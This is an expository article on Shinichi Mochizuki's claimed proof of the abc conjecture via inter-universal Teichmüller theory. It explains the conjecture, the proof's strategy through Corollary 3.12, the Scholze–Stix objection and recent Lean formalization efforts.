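# The unresolved dispute over Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

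## The abc conjecture and the proof Mochizuki announced in 2012

The abc conjecture is a statement in number theory about three whole numbers, two of which add up to the third. Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed it in 1985. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS), posted four long papers in which he claimed to prove it using his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). A small group of mathematicians around him holds that the proof is correct. Most of the field does not, and still considers the conjecture open, according to *Eine neue Geometrie*, an August 2026 report in the German magazine *Spektrum*.

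### The statement and two examples

Whole numbers are coprime when no prime divides all of them. The radical of a number is the product of the distinct primes dividing it, each taken once, so that 600 = 2³·3·5² has radical 2·3·5 = 30. Now take coprime a and b, add them to get c, and work out the radical of the product abc. It usually comes out far larger than c: for 4 + 127 = 131 it is 2·127·131 = 33,274. But for 1 + 8 = 9 the product is 72, whose only prime factors are 2 and 3, so the radical is 6, which is less than 9. Such triples are rare, and the conjecture puts a limit on how extreme they can be:

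For every ε above 0, only finitely many coprime triples a + b = c satisfy c > rad(abc)^(1+ε).

Number theorists define the quality of a triple as log c divided by log rad(abc), the power to which the radical must be raised to get c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the quality is log 9 / log 6, about 1.23. The conjecture is that for any threshold above 1, even 1.0001, only finitely many triples have a quality above it.

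The highest known quality belongs to a triple that Eric Reyssat discovered in 1987: 2 + 3¹⁰·109 = 23⁵, or 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343. Its radical is 2·3·23·109 = 15,042, so c is more than 400 times the radical, and the quality is about 1.63. Martin and Miao (2014) explain in *abc triples* that the fifth root of 109 is 2.5555554, very close to 23/9, so 109·9⁵, which equals 3¹⁰·109, is nearly equal to 23⁵.

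The conjecture needs both coprimality and ε. Without coprimality, the triples 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ would be counterexamples, because their radical is always 2 while c grows without limit. Without ε, the statement is false, as Martin and Miao show with the triples 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ. The middle number is always a multiple of 8, say 8k, so its radical is at most 2k, and the radical of the whole product is at most 2k·3 = 6k. Since c is 8k + 1, it exceeds the radical in infinitely many triples. However, the argument guarantees only a factor of about 4/3, which for large c puts the quality barely above 1.

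No computer search can settle the conjecture, because it is about all numbers. Martin and Miao counted 236 triples of quality 1.4 or more among numbers of up to twenty digits, but this is only suggestive. A counting argument that they adapt from Terence Tao gives a better reason to believe the conjecture. Among numbers of size about M, fewer than M^(1−ε) triples have radicals small enough to violate it. If three numbers of that size are drawn at random, the chance that two of them add up to the third is at most about 1 in M. So the expected number of violations at size M is below M^(−ε), and the total over M = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is finite. The argument assumes that numbers with small radicals behave like random ones under addition, which nobody can prove.

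Mathematicians have proved only far weaker bounds. The tightest general bound listed in *Variants on the abc-Conjecture using Alternative Quality Metrics* (2026) is c < exp(C·R^(1/3)·(ln R)³), where R is the radical and C is a constant. For a radical of one million, even with C set to 1 and the logarithmic factor dropped, this allows c to reach e¹⁰⁰, a 44-digit number. If the conjecture is true, c is never much more than proportional to R.

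A proof would matter because the abc conjecture has so many consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem is the simplest example. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ with x, y and z coprime, and put a = xⁿ, b = yⁿ, c = zⁿ. The product abc has the same prime factors as xyz, so its radical is less than z³, while c is zⁿ. The quality is therefore above n/3, which is at least 4/3 for every exponent from 4 upward, and the abc conjecture allows only finitely many such triples. This short argument gives nearly the theorem that took Andrew Wiles 129 pages to prove. *Lang's Height Conjecture and Szpiro's Conjecture* (2009) lists deeper consequences. One is Faltings' theorem, already proved by other means, that a sufficiently complex curve has only finitely many points with rational coordinates. Another, still open, is that infinitely many primes p exist for which p² does not divide 2^(p−1) − 1.

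### Elliptic curves, the Szpiro conjecture and height

Mochizuki works on a conjecture about elliptic curves, where more geometric tools are available, rather than directly on the equation a + b = c. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation y² = x³ + rx + s, provided the curve has no cusp and does not cross itself. Its discriminant is the whole number −16(4r³ + 27s²), computed from the most economical equation for the curve. The primes that divide the discriminant are those modulo which the curve has a cusp or crosses itself. The conductor is the product of those primes, most of them raised only to the first or second power. The conductor is therefore roughly the radical of the discriminant.

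Gerhard Frey turned this resemblance into a link by attaching the curve y² = x(x − a)(x + b) to a triple a + b = c. The right-hand side has roots 0, a and −b, and the distances between them are a, b and a + b = c. The discriminant of the equation is 16 times the square of the product of these distances, or 16(abc)². Laniewski and Müller (2026) state in *The quality plane of abc-triples and the decomposition into gains* that, up to a bounded power of 2, the discriminant is (abc)² and the conductor is rad(abc). For 1 + 8 = 9, the discriminant is 16·72² = 82,944 and the conductor is 6 times a power of 2.

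Lucien Szpiro conjectured in the early 1980s that for every ε above 0 the discriminant of an elliptic curve is at most a constant times the conductor to the power 6 + ε. For Frey's curves, this bounds abc by roughly the cube of the radical R. The abc conjecture implies that bound, since abc is less than c³, but arguing in the other direction gives a weaker result. When a is tiny, abc is only about c², so the bound yields c of at most about R^(3/2). Szpiro lowered the exponent to 6/5 by applying his conjecture to a second curve with the same conductor and a larger discriminant, but the abc conjecture requires 1 + ε.

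Oesterlé found the version that is fully equivalent to abc, now called the modified Szpiro conjecture. It replaces the discriminant with the larger of |r|³ and s². This helps because 4r³ and 27s² can nearly cancel, leaving a small discriminant on a curve with huge coefficients. For Frey's curve, shifting x to remove the x² term gives r = −(c² − ab)/3. Since ab is at most c²/4, |r| is at least c²/4, however small a is. Then |r|³ is at least c⁶/64, so the modified conjecture bounds c⁶ by a constant times R^(6+ε). Taking sixth roots gives the abc conjecture.

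The height of an elliptic curve is a real number that measures its arithmetic size. One version of it is the logarithm of the larger of |r|³ and s², which for Frey's curve equals 6 log c up to a bounded error. The abc conjecture therefore amounts to bounding the height by (6 + ε) times the logarithm of the conductor, plus a constant. Mochizuki's argument is meant to prove such a bound.

### Mochizuki and the four papers

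By 2012 Mochizuki was a recognized expert in anabelian geometry, according to *A Crisis of Identification* (Roberts 2019), an essay on the dispute. The field goes back to Alexander Grothendieck and studies how much of a number system or a curve one can recover from its symmetry group alone. Mochizuki's earlier papers had passed peer review and been well received, and number theorists took his claim seriously because of this record. He had developed IUT alone over more than twenty years, according to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern*. He released the papers without announcement on his institute's preprint server and his own website, and colleagues who came across them spread the word.

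Press accounts of the papers' total length range from about 500 pages to the 1,000 that Spektrum gives. In the first paper, Mochizuki constructs Hodge theaters, packages of data each attached to one copy of a number field (a number system slightly larger than the fractions) and an elliptic curve over it. In the second, he evaluates theta functions, classical functions attached to the curve, at chosen points. In the third, he joins many Hodge theaters into a grid, proves the paper's main result, Theorem 3.11, and derives from it an inequality, Corollary 3.12. In the fourth, he turns that inequality into numerical bounds and deduces the Szpiro and abc conjectures from them.

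These papers depend on a large body of Mochizuki's own earlier work, including his results in anabelian geometry, his study of theta functions and his theory of Frobenioids, structures he invented to carry arithmetic data. Few people had read that work. In 2019 Roberts searched MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical publications, and found three published papers that mention Frobenioids, all by Mochizuki, compared with 47 that mention perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze of Bonn introduced. Roberts adds that Mochizuki names Frobenioids as a prerequisite although his proof needs little of the general theory, which makes it hard for a newcomer to know what to read.

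There was also no easier result on which to test the method. Go Yamashita, a collaborator of Mochizuki's, has pointed out that the constructions of the first three papers form a single algorithm, that of Theorem 3.11, and that Corollary 3.12 comes directly after it. Other mathematicians soon used the new theories of Grothendieck and Scholze to solve smaller problems, which tested the theories. Readers of IUT had to work through nearly the whole argument before they reached anything they could check against known mathematics.

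The main dates since then are these:

- August 2012: Mochizuki posts the four papers.
- March to September 2018: Scholze and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt visit Kyoto, then write that Corollary 3.12 does not follow. Mochizuki answers that they have misunderstood the theory.
- April 2020: Two mathematicians at RIMS announce that the institute's journal, of which Mochizuki is chief editor, has accepted the papers.
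- March 2021: The journal publishes them.
- March 2026: ZEN University, an online university in Japan, publicly announces Project LANA, an international effort to check IUT with the computer language Lean. Its members had been at work since the autumn of 2023, according to *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026).
- April 2026: Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, reports on a Lean project of his own.
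- July 2026: The LANA team publishes an interim report and continues to suspend judgment on the proof, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026).

### How mathematicians accept a proof, and what Lean is

No official body rules on whether a proof is valid. The author makes an argument public, specialists read it and lecture on it, a journal sends it to referees, and eventually people either rely on the result or stop mentioning it. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, a blog post written three months after Mochizuki's papers appeared, argued that a proof must convince other mathematicians and that convincing them is the author's job. Errors are common and are usually handled without drama. Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and a referee, Nick Katz, found a gap; Wiles repaired it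 with Richard Taylor and published in 1995. The Harvard Gazette's *What it takes to solve math's toughest problems* (2026) describes a paper that Jordan Ellenberg and two co-authors posted in 2012. A colleague pointed out a problem the next year, and they spent weeks on it before retracting the paper. Journal publication matters less than outsiders tend to suppose. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, notes that Grigori Perelman never published his accepted proof of the Poincaré conjecture in a journal, whereas a false proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years after its publication in 1879. A case normally closes when the author concedes the error or answers it in a way the critics accept. Mochizuki has not conceded an error, and his answers have not satisfied Scholze and Stix.

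Mathematicians can also check a proof with Lean, a programming language for writing definitions and proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can test every step against basic axioms. Leonardo de Moura created this proof assistant in 2013 at Microsoft, where engineers used such tools to show that software had no bugs. The kernel could itself contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and an error in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language is called formalization. People who do it build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already written in Lean, and must supply whatever it lacks. That used to take teams years. In 2026 an AI model at Anthropic formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days,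 in 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and the kernel cannot test a step that nobody can spell out. Roberts argued in 2019 that mathematicians would have to understand the IUT proof before anyone could formalize it, and noted that the statement of Theorem 3.11 alone runs to more than five pages.

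## How the argument is meant to bound the height of an elliptic curve

Mochizuki aims to prove that N·h ≤ h + E, where h is the height of an elliptic curve, N is a number greater than 1, and E is an error term that depends mainly on the primes dividing the curve's conductor. Solving for h gives h ≤ E/(N − 1), the kind of bound the Szpiro conjecture requires. In his April 2026 summary, Mochizuki introduces the idea with a toy model that involves little more than whole numbers.

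### Two copies of a ring joined by a power map

A ring is a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as the whole numbers. With an exponent N of, say, 3, the map that sends every nonzero x to x³ preserves multiplication. For example, 2 goes to 8, 3 goes to 27, and their product 6 goes to 216, which is 8·27. The map does not preserve addition, since their sum 5 goes to 125, while 8 + 27 is 35.

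Mochizuki takes two copies of the ring and marks their elements † and ‡ to tell them apart. He glues the copies by matching each x in the ‡ copy with x^N in the † copy, so when N = 3, ‡2 corresponds to †8. The gluing preserves multiplication but not addition. The labels are essential because without them, gluing with N = 3 would imply that x = x³ for every whole number, which is true only of 0, 1 and −1. Scholze and Stix later disputed whether the proof may treat the two copies as one.

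The toy model also includes a group of symmetries, which are rearrangements of the ring that respect both addition and multiplication. A symmetry that sends x to y also sends x^N to y^N, so the gluing is compatible with the symmetries. If we record only how the symmetries combine, and not what they act on, the two copies have the same group.

The copies therefore share their multiplication and an abstract group. The task is to find a single algorithm that recovers enough of the addition in both copies at once from this shared data, with a small error. The height of a whole number x is log|x|, and log|x^N| = N·log|x|, so the gluing matches an object of height h with one of height N·h. If the shared data determines the height up to an error E, then h and N·h differ by at most E.

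Mochizuki concedes that the task looks "hopelessly intractable" at first glance, even for the whole numbers. He points to two known cases in which something like it works. One is arithmetic modulo a prime. When N is a prime p, the numbers (x + y)^p and x^p + y^p always leave the same remainder on division by p. In the example above, 125 and 35 both leave remainder 2 on division by 3. If only the remainders are kept, the map no longer appears to disturb addition, but each number is known less exactly. IUT relies on the same trade of exactness for compatibility with addition.

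### A case where the method proves a bound

The other known case is Gerd Faltings's argument about elliptic curves, the established argument closest to what Mochizuki wants to do. It requires p-adic numbers, a number system in which a number is small when a high power of the prime p divides it.

Suppose an elliptic curve crosses itself modulo p. John Tate showed that, after a harmless enlargement of the number system, a single p-adic number q, called the Tate parameter, describes the curve. Its points correspond to the nonzero p-adic numbers, with two numbers giving the same point if their ratio is a power of q. The same power of p divides q and the curve's discriminant. For example, the Frey curve of 1 + 8 = 9 has discriminant 2¹⁰·3⁴, so at the prime 3, q is divisible by 3 exactly four times. The Tate parameters at all such primes together give the part of the height that comes from primes.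 The rest comes from the ordinary size of the numbers involved.

For another prime l, merging any two points that differ by an l-th root of unity gives a new elliptic curve with Tate parameter q^l. This multiplies the contribution of p to the height by l. If one subgroup of the curve had this effect at every relevant prime, the whole prime part of the height would be multiplied by l. But Faltings proved that taking the quotient by such a subgroup raises the height by at most ½ log l. If we ignore the ordinary-size part, which needs its own estimate, then l·h ≤ h + ½ log l, and so h ≤ log l/(2(l − 1)).

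Mochizuki, Fesenko and colleagues (2022) prove a precise version of this by classical methods in *Explicit Estimates in Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory*, for curves whose defining parameter is rational or lies in an imaginary quadratic field. If such a curve has a suitable subgroup of order l, and l does not divide the exponents of its Tate parameters, then the prime part of its height is below an absolute constant.

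But most curves have no suitable subgroup. A curve has l + 1 subgroups of order l, and the symmetries of the number field permute them. For the curves in IUT, Mochizuki requires so many symmetries that none of these subgroups stays fixed. Taylor Dupuy and Anton Hilado, mathematicians outside his group, wrote a series of papers putting his inequality into ordinary notation. One of these papers, *The Statement of Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12, Initial Theta Data* (2020), describes some of the auxiliary choices at the start of IUT as simulating the missing subgroup. An earlier attempt by Mochizuki, in the 1990s, failed because it lacked such a subgroup.

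### Hodge theaters and the two links

IUT starts from initial theta data, which consist of a number field F, an elliptic curve over F, a prime l of at least 5, a set of odd primes at which the curve's reduction crosses itself, and some auxiliary choices. F must contain √−1 and the coordinates of all points on the curve of order dividing 30, and l must not divide the exponents of the Tate parameters. Mochizuki's full definition takes three pages. Dupuy and Hilado construct a complete example from a curve of conductor 11, which shows that the conditions can be met.

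Each Hodge theater is a full copy of this situation. Mochizuki (2018), in *Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory III*, calls the theaters "miniature models of conventional scheme theory". Scheme theory is the standard language of algebraic geometry. A theater contains symmetry groups and number systems with their multiplication. Mochizuki joins theaters in two ways.

In the actual argument, the Θ-link plays the role of the N-th power map, and its powers come from a theta function. Replacing x by q^j·x in the series ϑ(x) = Σ q^(n²)·x^(2n), summed over all integers n, changes the exponent of q from n² to n² + 2nj = (n + j)² − j². This gives ϑ(q^j·x) = q^(−j²)·x^(−2j)·ϑ(x), so at x = 1 the ratio ϑ(1)/ϑ(q^j) is q^(j²). Mochizuki works with a root of such a function and normalizes it differently, but the squares in the exponents arise in the same way.

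The Θ-link matches the whole collection of values q^(j²), for j from 1 to (l − 1)/2, in one theater with q in the next. Here q is the 2l-th root of the Tate parameter. The values q^(j²) define an object called the Θ-pilot, and q defines one called the q-pilot. The link also matches the p-adic units (the numbers that p does not divide) and the symmetry groups on the two sides. The toy model's single exponent N therefore corresponds to the average of several exponents, 1, 4, 9 and so on, in the theory.

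Like the cube map, the Θ-link does not preserve addition. Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory*, a tutorial by someone who visited Mochizuki several times and came to agree with the basic criticisms of Scholze and Stix, plots the additive error over a finite field for j = 2. The tutorial traces the theory's name to Teichmüller's work on surfaces, where a deformation can stretch one of two real dimensions and leave the other unchanged. Mochizuki treats a ring's addition and multiplication as its two dimensions and deforms only the addition.

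The log-link uses the p-adic logarithm, which turns products into sums because log(xy) = log x + log y. It applies the logarithm to the units of one theater, so that multiplication of those units becomes addition in the next theater. Unlike the Θ-link, the log-link does not change volumes.

Mochizuki arranges infinitely many theaters in a grid, with Θ-links along the rows and log-links up the columns. The order in which one follows the links matters. In the toy model, taking the N-th power and then the logarithm gives N·log x, while taking the logarithm first gives (log x)^N. He therefore uses data that stay the same all the way up a column, namely the symmetry groups. Keeping only these groups from the theaters of a column leaves a purely group-theoretic version that is the same for the whole column.

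Another advantage of the group-theoretic versions is that the groups on the two sides of a Θ-link can be swapped without changing how they relate to the shared data. The power map lacks this symmetry because one side holds x and the other x^N. Most of the argument takes place on two complete columns joined by a single Θ-link, an arrangement Mochizuki calls the infinite H.

### Rebuilding numbers from groups

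Mochizuki uses anabelian geometry to return from groups to numbers. His earlier theorems recover a p-adic field, with both its addition and its multiplication, from the symmetry group of a suitable curve over that field. The symmetry group of the field itself determines less, and different p-adic fields can have the same one. According to Dupuy and Hilado, it still determines the multiplicative structure, a separate additive structure, and a way of measuring volume in the additive structure. It does not determine how addition and multiplication fit together. The two sides of a Θ-link have the field's symmetry group in common, so Mochizuki states his final comparison in terms of volumes.

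The p-adic integers have total volume 1, and the multiples of p^k among them have volume 1/p^k, whose logarithm is −k·log p. A number divisible by a high power of p thus gives a region with a very negative log-volume. For the curve attached to 1 + 8 = 9, the multiples of the Tate parameter at 3 have volume 1/81 in the 3-adic integers, so their log-volume is −4·log 3, or about −4.4.

Mochizuki measures these regions inside containers called log-shells. The log-shell at p consists of the logarithms of the units, divided by 2p. For the ordinary p-adic numbers with p odd, it is the set of p-adic integers. In the general case, it is likewise the set of local integers at all but finitely many primes. The exceptions are among the primes that ramify (become divisible by the square of a prime factor) in the larger number field that IUT attaches to the curve. Apart from a limited set of other primes,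 the ramified primes are those dividing the conductor, which is why the conductor appears in the final inequality.

### The three indeterminacies

The description of the Θ-pilot that comes out of the reconstruction is blurred in three ways, which Mochizuki labels Ind1, Ind2 and Ind3:

- Ind1 comes from the groups. An abstract group can usually be matched with a copy of itself in many ways, and the shared data do not single out one of them. Mochizuki must allow them all, along with some reshuffling of the factors from which he builds the container.
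- Ind2 comes from the units, which have rearrangements of their own even when the group stays fixed. These act on the container as linear maps that carry the log-shell onto itself.
- Ind3 comes from the columns. The logarithm does not carry the integers of one theater exactly onto those of the next, but the log-shell contains both. The result is an upper bound on a region where one would have liked an exact description.

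Each map in Ind1 and Ind2 leaves volumes unchanged. The volume grows because Mochizuki has to take the union of all possible images of the region and then enclose it in a hull, the smallest product of p-adic discs that contains it.

A small example of my own devising is unnecessary to see the effect if one takes the simplest container, pairs of p-adic integers.

The pairs whose first number is a multiple of p fill 1/p of the container. The maps that preserve the container include one that swaps the two numbers and others that mix them. Together, the images of the region under these maps cover every pair, so the hull is the whole container and the log-volume rises by log p. By contrast, every map that preserves the container also preserves the region of pairs in which both numbers are multiples of p², so its log-volume does not change. Blurring destroys the finer shape of a region but preserves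 a factor common to the whole container. The powers q^(j²) act as common factors of this kind, up to rounding, so their sizes can still be recovered after the blurring.

### Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12

IUT III claims, in Theorem 3.11, that an algorithm with the required properties exists. The algorithm takes the data that the two sides of the Θ-link share and produces a region, inside the container, that describes the Θ-pilot up to the three indeterminacies. Mochizuki calls this region the multiradial representation because he pictures the different ring structures as spokes that meet at the shared data.

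Corollary 3.12 then compares two sizes. In the notation of Dupuy and Hilado it reads

−deg(P_q) ≤ −deg(P_hull(U_Θ)),

where P_q is the q-pilot and U_Θ is the blurred region for the Θ-pilot. Each side is a log-volume, so the corollary amounts to the claim that the q-pilot is no larger than the hull of the blurred Θ-pilot. Dupuy and Hilado caution that a log-volume here is a weighted average of logarithms of volumes, taken over the values of j and over the primes of the field. They also state emphatically that the corollary is an inequality between two real numbers, because Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had asked at a 2015 workshop whether it was even that.

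The smallest permitted prime, l = 5, shows how the inequality produces a bound. What follows is a simplified example that treats the blurring as a single number. For l = 5, j takes the values 1 and 2, so the factors j² are 1 and 4, with mean 2.5. Write h for the degree of the q-pilot, a positive number proportional to the logarithm of the discriminant. The q-pilot has log-volume −h. Without blurring, the Θ-pilot has log-volume −2.5h, and the corollary would be the false statement −h ≤ −2.5h. Blurring raises the right-hand side by some amount E, which gives

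−h ≤ −2.5h + E, and therefore h ≤ E/1.5.

If E is 6, for instance, h can be at most 4. A curve with h = 10 would require −10 ≤ −19.

The figures agree with the papers. The mean of the factors j² is l(l + 1)/12, which is 2.5 for l = 5. *Probabilistic Szpiro, Baby Szpiro, and Explicit Szpiro from Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12* (Dupuy and Hilado, 2020) derives a bound of the same form, h ≤ a/(b − 1), where b is the coefficient of h on the right and a is the error. Taking l = 3 would give no bound on h, since j could only be 1, the mean would be 1, and h would cancel.

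### From the corollary to the Szpiro conjecture

Once one grants the corollary, what remains is to estimate E. Dupuy and Hilado do this by enclosing the blurred region in discs and averaging their logarithmic radii over j. The main terms measure how strongly each prime ramifies, and they come with a coefficient of about l/4. On the other side, h is log|Δ|/(2l), where Δ is the discriminant and the logarithm is divided by the degree of the field. Multiplying by l(l + 1)/12 − 1 gives roughly (l/24)·log|Δ|. So for large l the inequality is approximately

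(l/24)·log|Δ| ≤ (l/4)·(ramification terms),

and dividing by l/24 gives the 6 of the Szpiro conjecture.

For finite l the coefficient is 6 + (24l + 72)/(l² + l − 12), which is about 16.7 for l = 5, 6.24 for l = 101 and 6.02 for l = 1009. A larger l lowers the coefficient but increases the additive error. When Dupuy and Hilado replace the ramification terms by the conductor and the discriminant of the field, their cruder estimates give an exponent of 24 plus a small term, and a constant factor whose logarithm grows like l⁴. They say that their inequalities are strictly weaker than Mochizuki's and leave much room for improvement.

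Mochizuki, in *Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory IV*, makes a sharper estimate and chooses l separately for each curve. If H is the total logarithmic size of the curve's Tate parameters, l is at least √H and at most √H times a factor that grows only logarithmically with H. As H increases, so does l, and the coefficient approaches 6, while the additive error stays small compared with H. The resulting theorem is

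(1/6)·H ≤ (1 + ε)·(log-different + log-conductor) + C.

The log-different measures ramification in the field over which the curve is defined and is zero for the rational numbers. Multiplying the bound by 6 gives a Szpiro inequality with exponent 6(1 + ε) for all curves of a certain type outside a set of bounded height.

The theorem applies only to curves whose defining parameter keeps a fixed distance from 0, 1 and infinity, both in ordinary size and at the prime 2. For a triple a + b = c, this means that a, b and c are of comparable size. The product abc is then about c³, so bounding abc by R^(3+ε), where R is the radical of abc, gives c ≤ R^(1+ε) up to a constant, without the usual loss in the exponent. For triples in which a is tiny, Mochizuki relies on an earlier result of his own, which uses covering maps to move them to the balanced case over a larger number field.

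### Explicit constants and Fermat's Last Theorem

IUT IV does not give numerical values for its constants. Mochizuki, Ivan Fesenko, Yuichiro Hoshi, Arata Minamide and Wojciech Porowski supplied them in their 2022 paper. The original theory could not handle the prime 2, because the points at which Mochizuki evaluates the theta function behave badly there. Those points come from points of order 2 on the curve. Porowski noticed that points of order 6 would work at every prime, and that no other order would. With that change, the five obtain the following for coprime a + b = c and any ε up to 1:

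abc ≤ 16·max{exp(1.7·10³⁰·ε^(−166/81)), R^(3(1+ε))}.

The corresponding bound on c has exponent 3(1 + ε)/2, which is weaker than the abc conjecture because the paper does not use the covering maps that deal with unbalanced triples.

The constant is so large that no computer search could find a counterexample to the inequality. Even with ε = 1, every triple whose product abc has fewer than about 7·10²⁹ digits satisfies it automatically. The triples that Martin and Miao counted have at most twenty digits each.

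Fermat's Last Theorem for large exponents follows quickly. Suppose x^p + y^p = z^p with p a prime of at least 11. Since the radical is again less than z³, the bound on c with ε = 1 becomes

z^p ≤ 2^(5/2)·max{exp(8.5·10²⁹), z⁹}.

Since z^p is too big for the second option, p·log z is at most about 8.5·10²⁹. Elementary arguments show that any solution would have to involve very large numbers, and Mochizuki and his co-authors conclude that none exists for p > 1.615·10¹⁴. (A lower bound of about p^p on z would give that figure.)

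Mochizuki and colleagues use other people's results to cover the remaining prime exponents p in Fermat's Last Theorem. When p does not divide xyz, a numerical result of Don Coppersmith is enough. When it does, an estimate by Preda Mihăilescu and Michael Rassias lowers the threshold to 257, and classical work by Harry Vandiver handles the smaller primes. Mochizuki and colleagues call the result an "unconditional new alternative proof" of the theorem. The proof is conditional for anyone who doubts Corollary 3.12, since the inequality rests on a slightly modified version of IUT that includes the same corollary. The truth of Fermat's Last Theorem is not evidence for the corollary, since a false premise can lead to a true conclusion.

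### The step in dispute

Most of this chain is uncontroversial. Mochizuki writes that neither his results from 1995 to 2015 nor the numerical part in IUT IV has ever been a source of debate, and that the same is largely true of the constructions in IUT I and II. Dupuy and Hilado's work supports him on the numerical part. They reached a Szpiro-type inequality by their own route, assuming only Corollary 3.12 and one estimate at the real and complex places. They state that they do not prove the corollary.

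The contested passage is the short one from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki argues that the only data the algorithm of Theorem 3.11 uses from the Θ-pilot's side of the link is of a kind that the q-pilot's side also has, so one can run the algorithm with the q-pilot's own data as input. The output is a region that describes the Θ-pilot in terms of the q-pilot's ring structure. Because the Θ-link matches the two pilots, he concludes that the q-pilot's log-volume cannot exceed that of the hull. Both log-volumes belong to a single ring structure, so one can compare them as ordinary real numbers.

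In the April 2026 summary, Mochizuki divides this passage into smaller steps, with an intermediate statement he calls "Theorem 3.11.5", so that he can write the last step in Lean. He considers the passage "not so difficult" and thinks attention belongs on the proof of Theorem 3.11 instead. Yet he also says the final comparison corresponds to the essential nontrivial content of the theory, namely that the height equals N times itself up to a small discrepancy. He reports being told that it is inconceivable for the abc inequality to follow from such simple logic.

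The unresolved question in Project LANA's interim report (2026) concerns this same final stage. One can construct an object directly from the q-pilot in its own ring structure, or reconstruct one from group-theoretic data. The argument depends on how these two objects are related.

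## The Scholze–Stix objection to Corollary 3.12 and Mochizuki's answer

Scholze and Stix spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 going through the theory with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, a ten-page note dated 16 July 2018, Scholze and Stix concluded that there is no proof and that small modifications would not produce one. They grant that Corollary 3.12, as Mochizuki states it, would give the bound on the height. They object that his derivation compares two real numbers measured on different scales, and that the inequality becomes vacuous when the scales agree.

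### The simplifications

Scholze and Stix begin by restating IUT in more familiar terms, with a plain elliptic curve in place of each Hodge theater. A Hodge theater bundles many groups and number systems, all built from one elliptic curve. Citing several results in IUT I, they argue that choosing a theater amounts to choosing a curve isomorphic to the original, because each determines the other and both have the same two symmetries, the identity and the map that sends every point to its negative.

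Scholze and Stix treat the curve's fundamental group, the group of symmetries of its coverings, in the same way. One of Mochizuki's own theorems implies that, for the curves IUT uses, every isomorphism between two such groups comes from an isomorphism between the curves. Replacing the curves by their groups therefore creates no new ways of matching them up. Scholze and Stix write that they could not find any point where the argument needs these groups.

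Mochizuki relates two copies of a group through what he calls the full poly-isomorphism, the set of all isomorphisms between them. Scholze and Stix instead pick one isomorphism. Since every copy comes from the same curve, they choose the one that sends each element to itself. They report that this caused no problem that a looser choice would have solved.

At each prime where the curve crosses itself, the Θ-link keeps only the local symmetry group with its action on the units, and a copy of the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which stand for powers. On one side of the link, the generator, 1, stands for the p-adic number q, and on the other it stands for the collection of values q^(j²). If we forget what the generator stands for, the two sides are identical. Scholze and Stix call the bare generator the abstract pilot object and the p-adic numbers it stands for the concrete pilot object.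 They object that Mochizuki does not properly distinguish the two.

Scholze and Stix admit that their simplifications are radical and that someone might accuse them of removing the mathematics at the core of the proof. They respond that Mochizuki accepted some of the simplifications in Kyoto and could not convince them that the others were illegitimate. They also say they are certain that the problem would remain if every subtlety were restored, but they offer no proof. They add that their simplifications make Theorem 3.11 trivial rather than false.

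### Six copies of the real line

IUT represents sizes as points on an ordered line that Mochizuki extracts from each theater. One can add, compare and stretch these points, but nothing on the line marks the number 1. To read a size as a number, one has to match the line with the real numbers, and the result depends on the scale of the match, as the number for a length depends on whether one measures in centimeters or inches.

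In Kyoto, Scholze and Stix drew all the lines in the comparison. There are three on each side of the Θ-link: one for the abstract pilot, one for the concrete pilot (on the Θ side, one for each j), and the ordinary real numbers, in which one reads off degrees. Six identifications join them in a closed loop. The Θ-link identifies the two abstract lines, and the ordinary real numbers are the same on both sides.

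We can follow the loop in the example with l = 5, where the factors j² are 1 and 4 and their mean is 2.5. Suppose the q-pilot has degree h = 10.

1. On the q side, the abstract pilot stands for q, which has degree 10.
2. On the Θ side, the concrete pilot has degree 10 for j = 1 and 40 for j = 2, which averages 25.
3. For the abstract Θ-pilot to stand for these values, its line must be matched with the real numbers at a scale 2.5 times larger than the natural one.
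4. The Θ-link sends the abstract Θ-pilot to the abstract q-pilot, which already has degree 10.

Going once round the loop therefore multiplies a value by 2.5, like a chain of currency exchanges that turns 10 euros into 25. Mathematicians call such a factor monodromy. It is j² for a single j and l(l + 1)/12 when averaged over j.

Scholze and Stix note that one choice of scales does close the loop. If one uses each line's natural unit, the factor is 1. But the abstract Θ-pilot then has degree h, like the q-pilot, and the factors j² vanish from the inequality. For l = 5, they approximate the blurring E as 1.5d, where d is the logarithmic root discriminant, a measure of ramification in the number field. With the factors j², the corollary becomes −h ≤ −2.5h + 1.5d, which gives h ≤ d, a nontrivial bound on the curve. Without them, it becomes −h ≤ −h + 1.5d, which simplifies to 0 ≤ d and holds for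 every elliptic curve because d is never negative.

### Blurring as large as the gap

On the final day in Kyoto, Mochizuki answered that the loop does close, up to the blurring that the indeterminacies introduce. Scholze and Stix doubted that this helps, because the gap between the two readings grows like l². The blurring would have to be at least that large, and they consider an inequality that loose useless.

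In the example, a curve with h = 10 has a Θ-pilot of degree 25, so the blurring has to cover a gap of 15. If E is 15, the corollary gives h ≤ 15/1.5 = 10. If h is 1,000, the gap is 1,500, and setting E to 1,500 gives a bound of 1,000. In general E must be at least 1.5h, so the corollary's bound is always at least h and doesn't restrict it.

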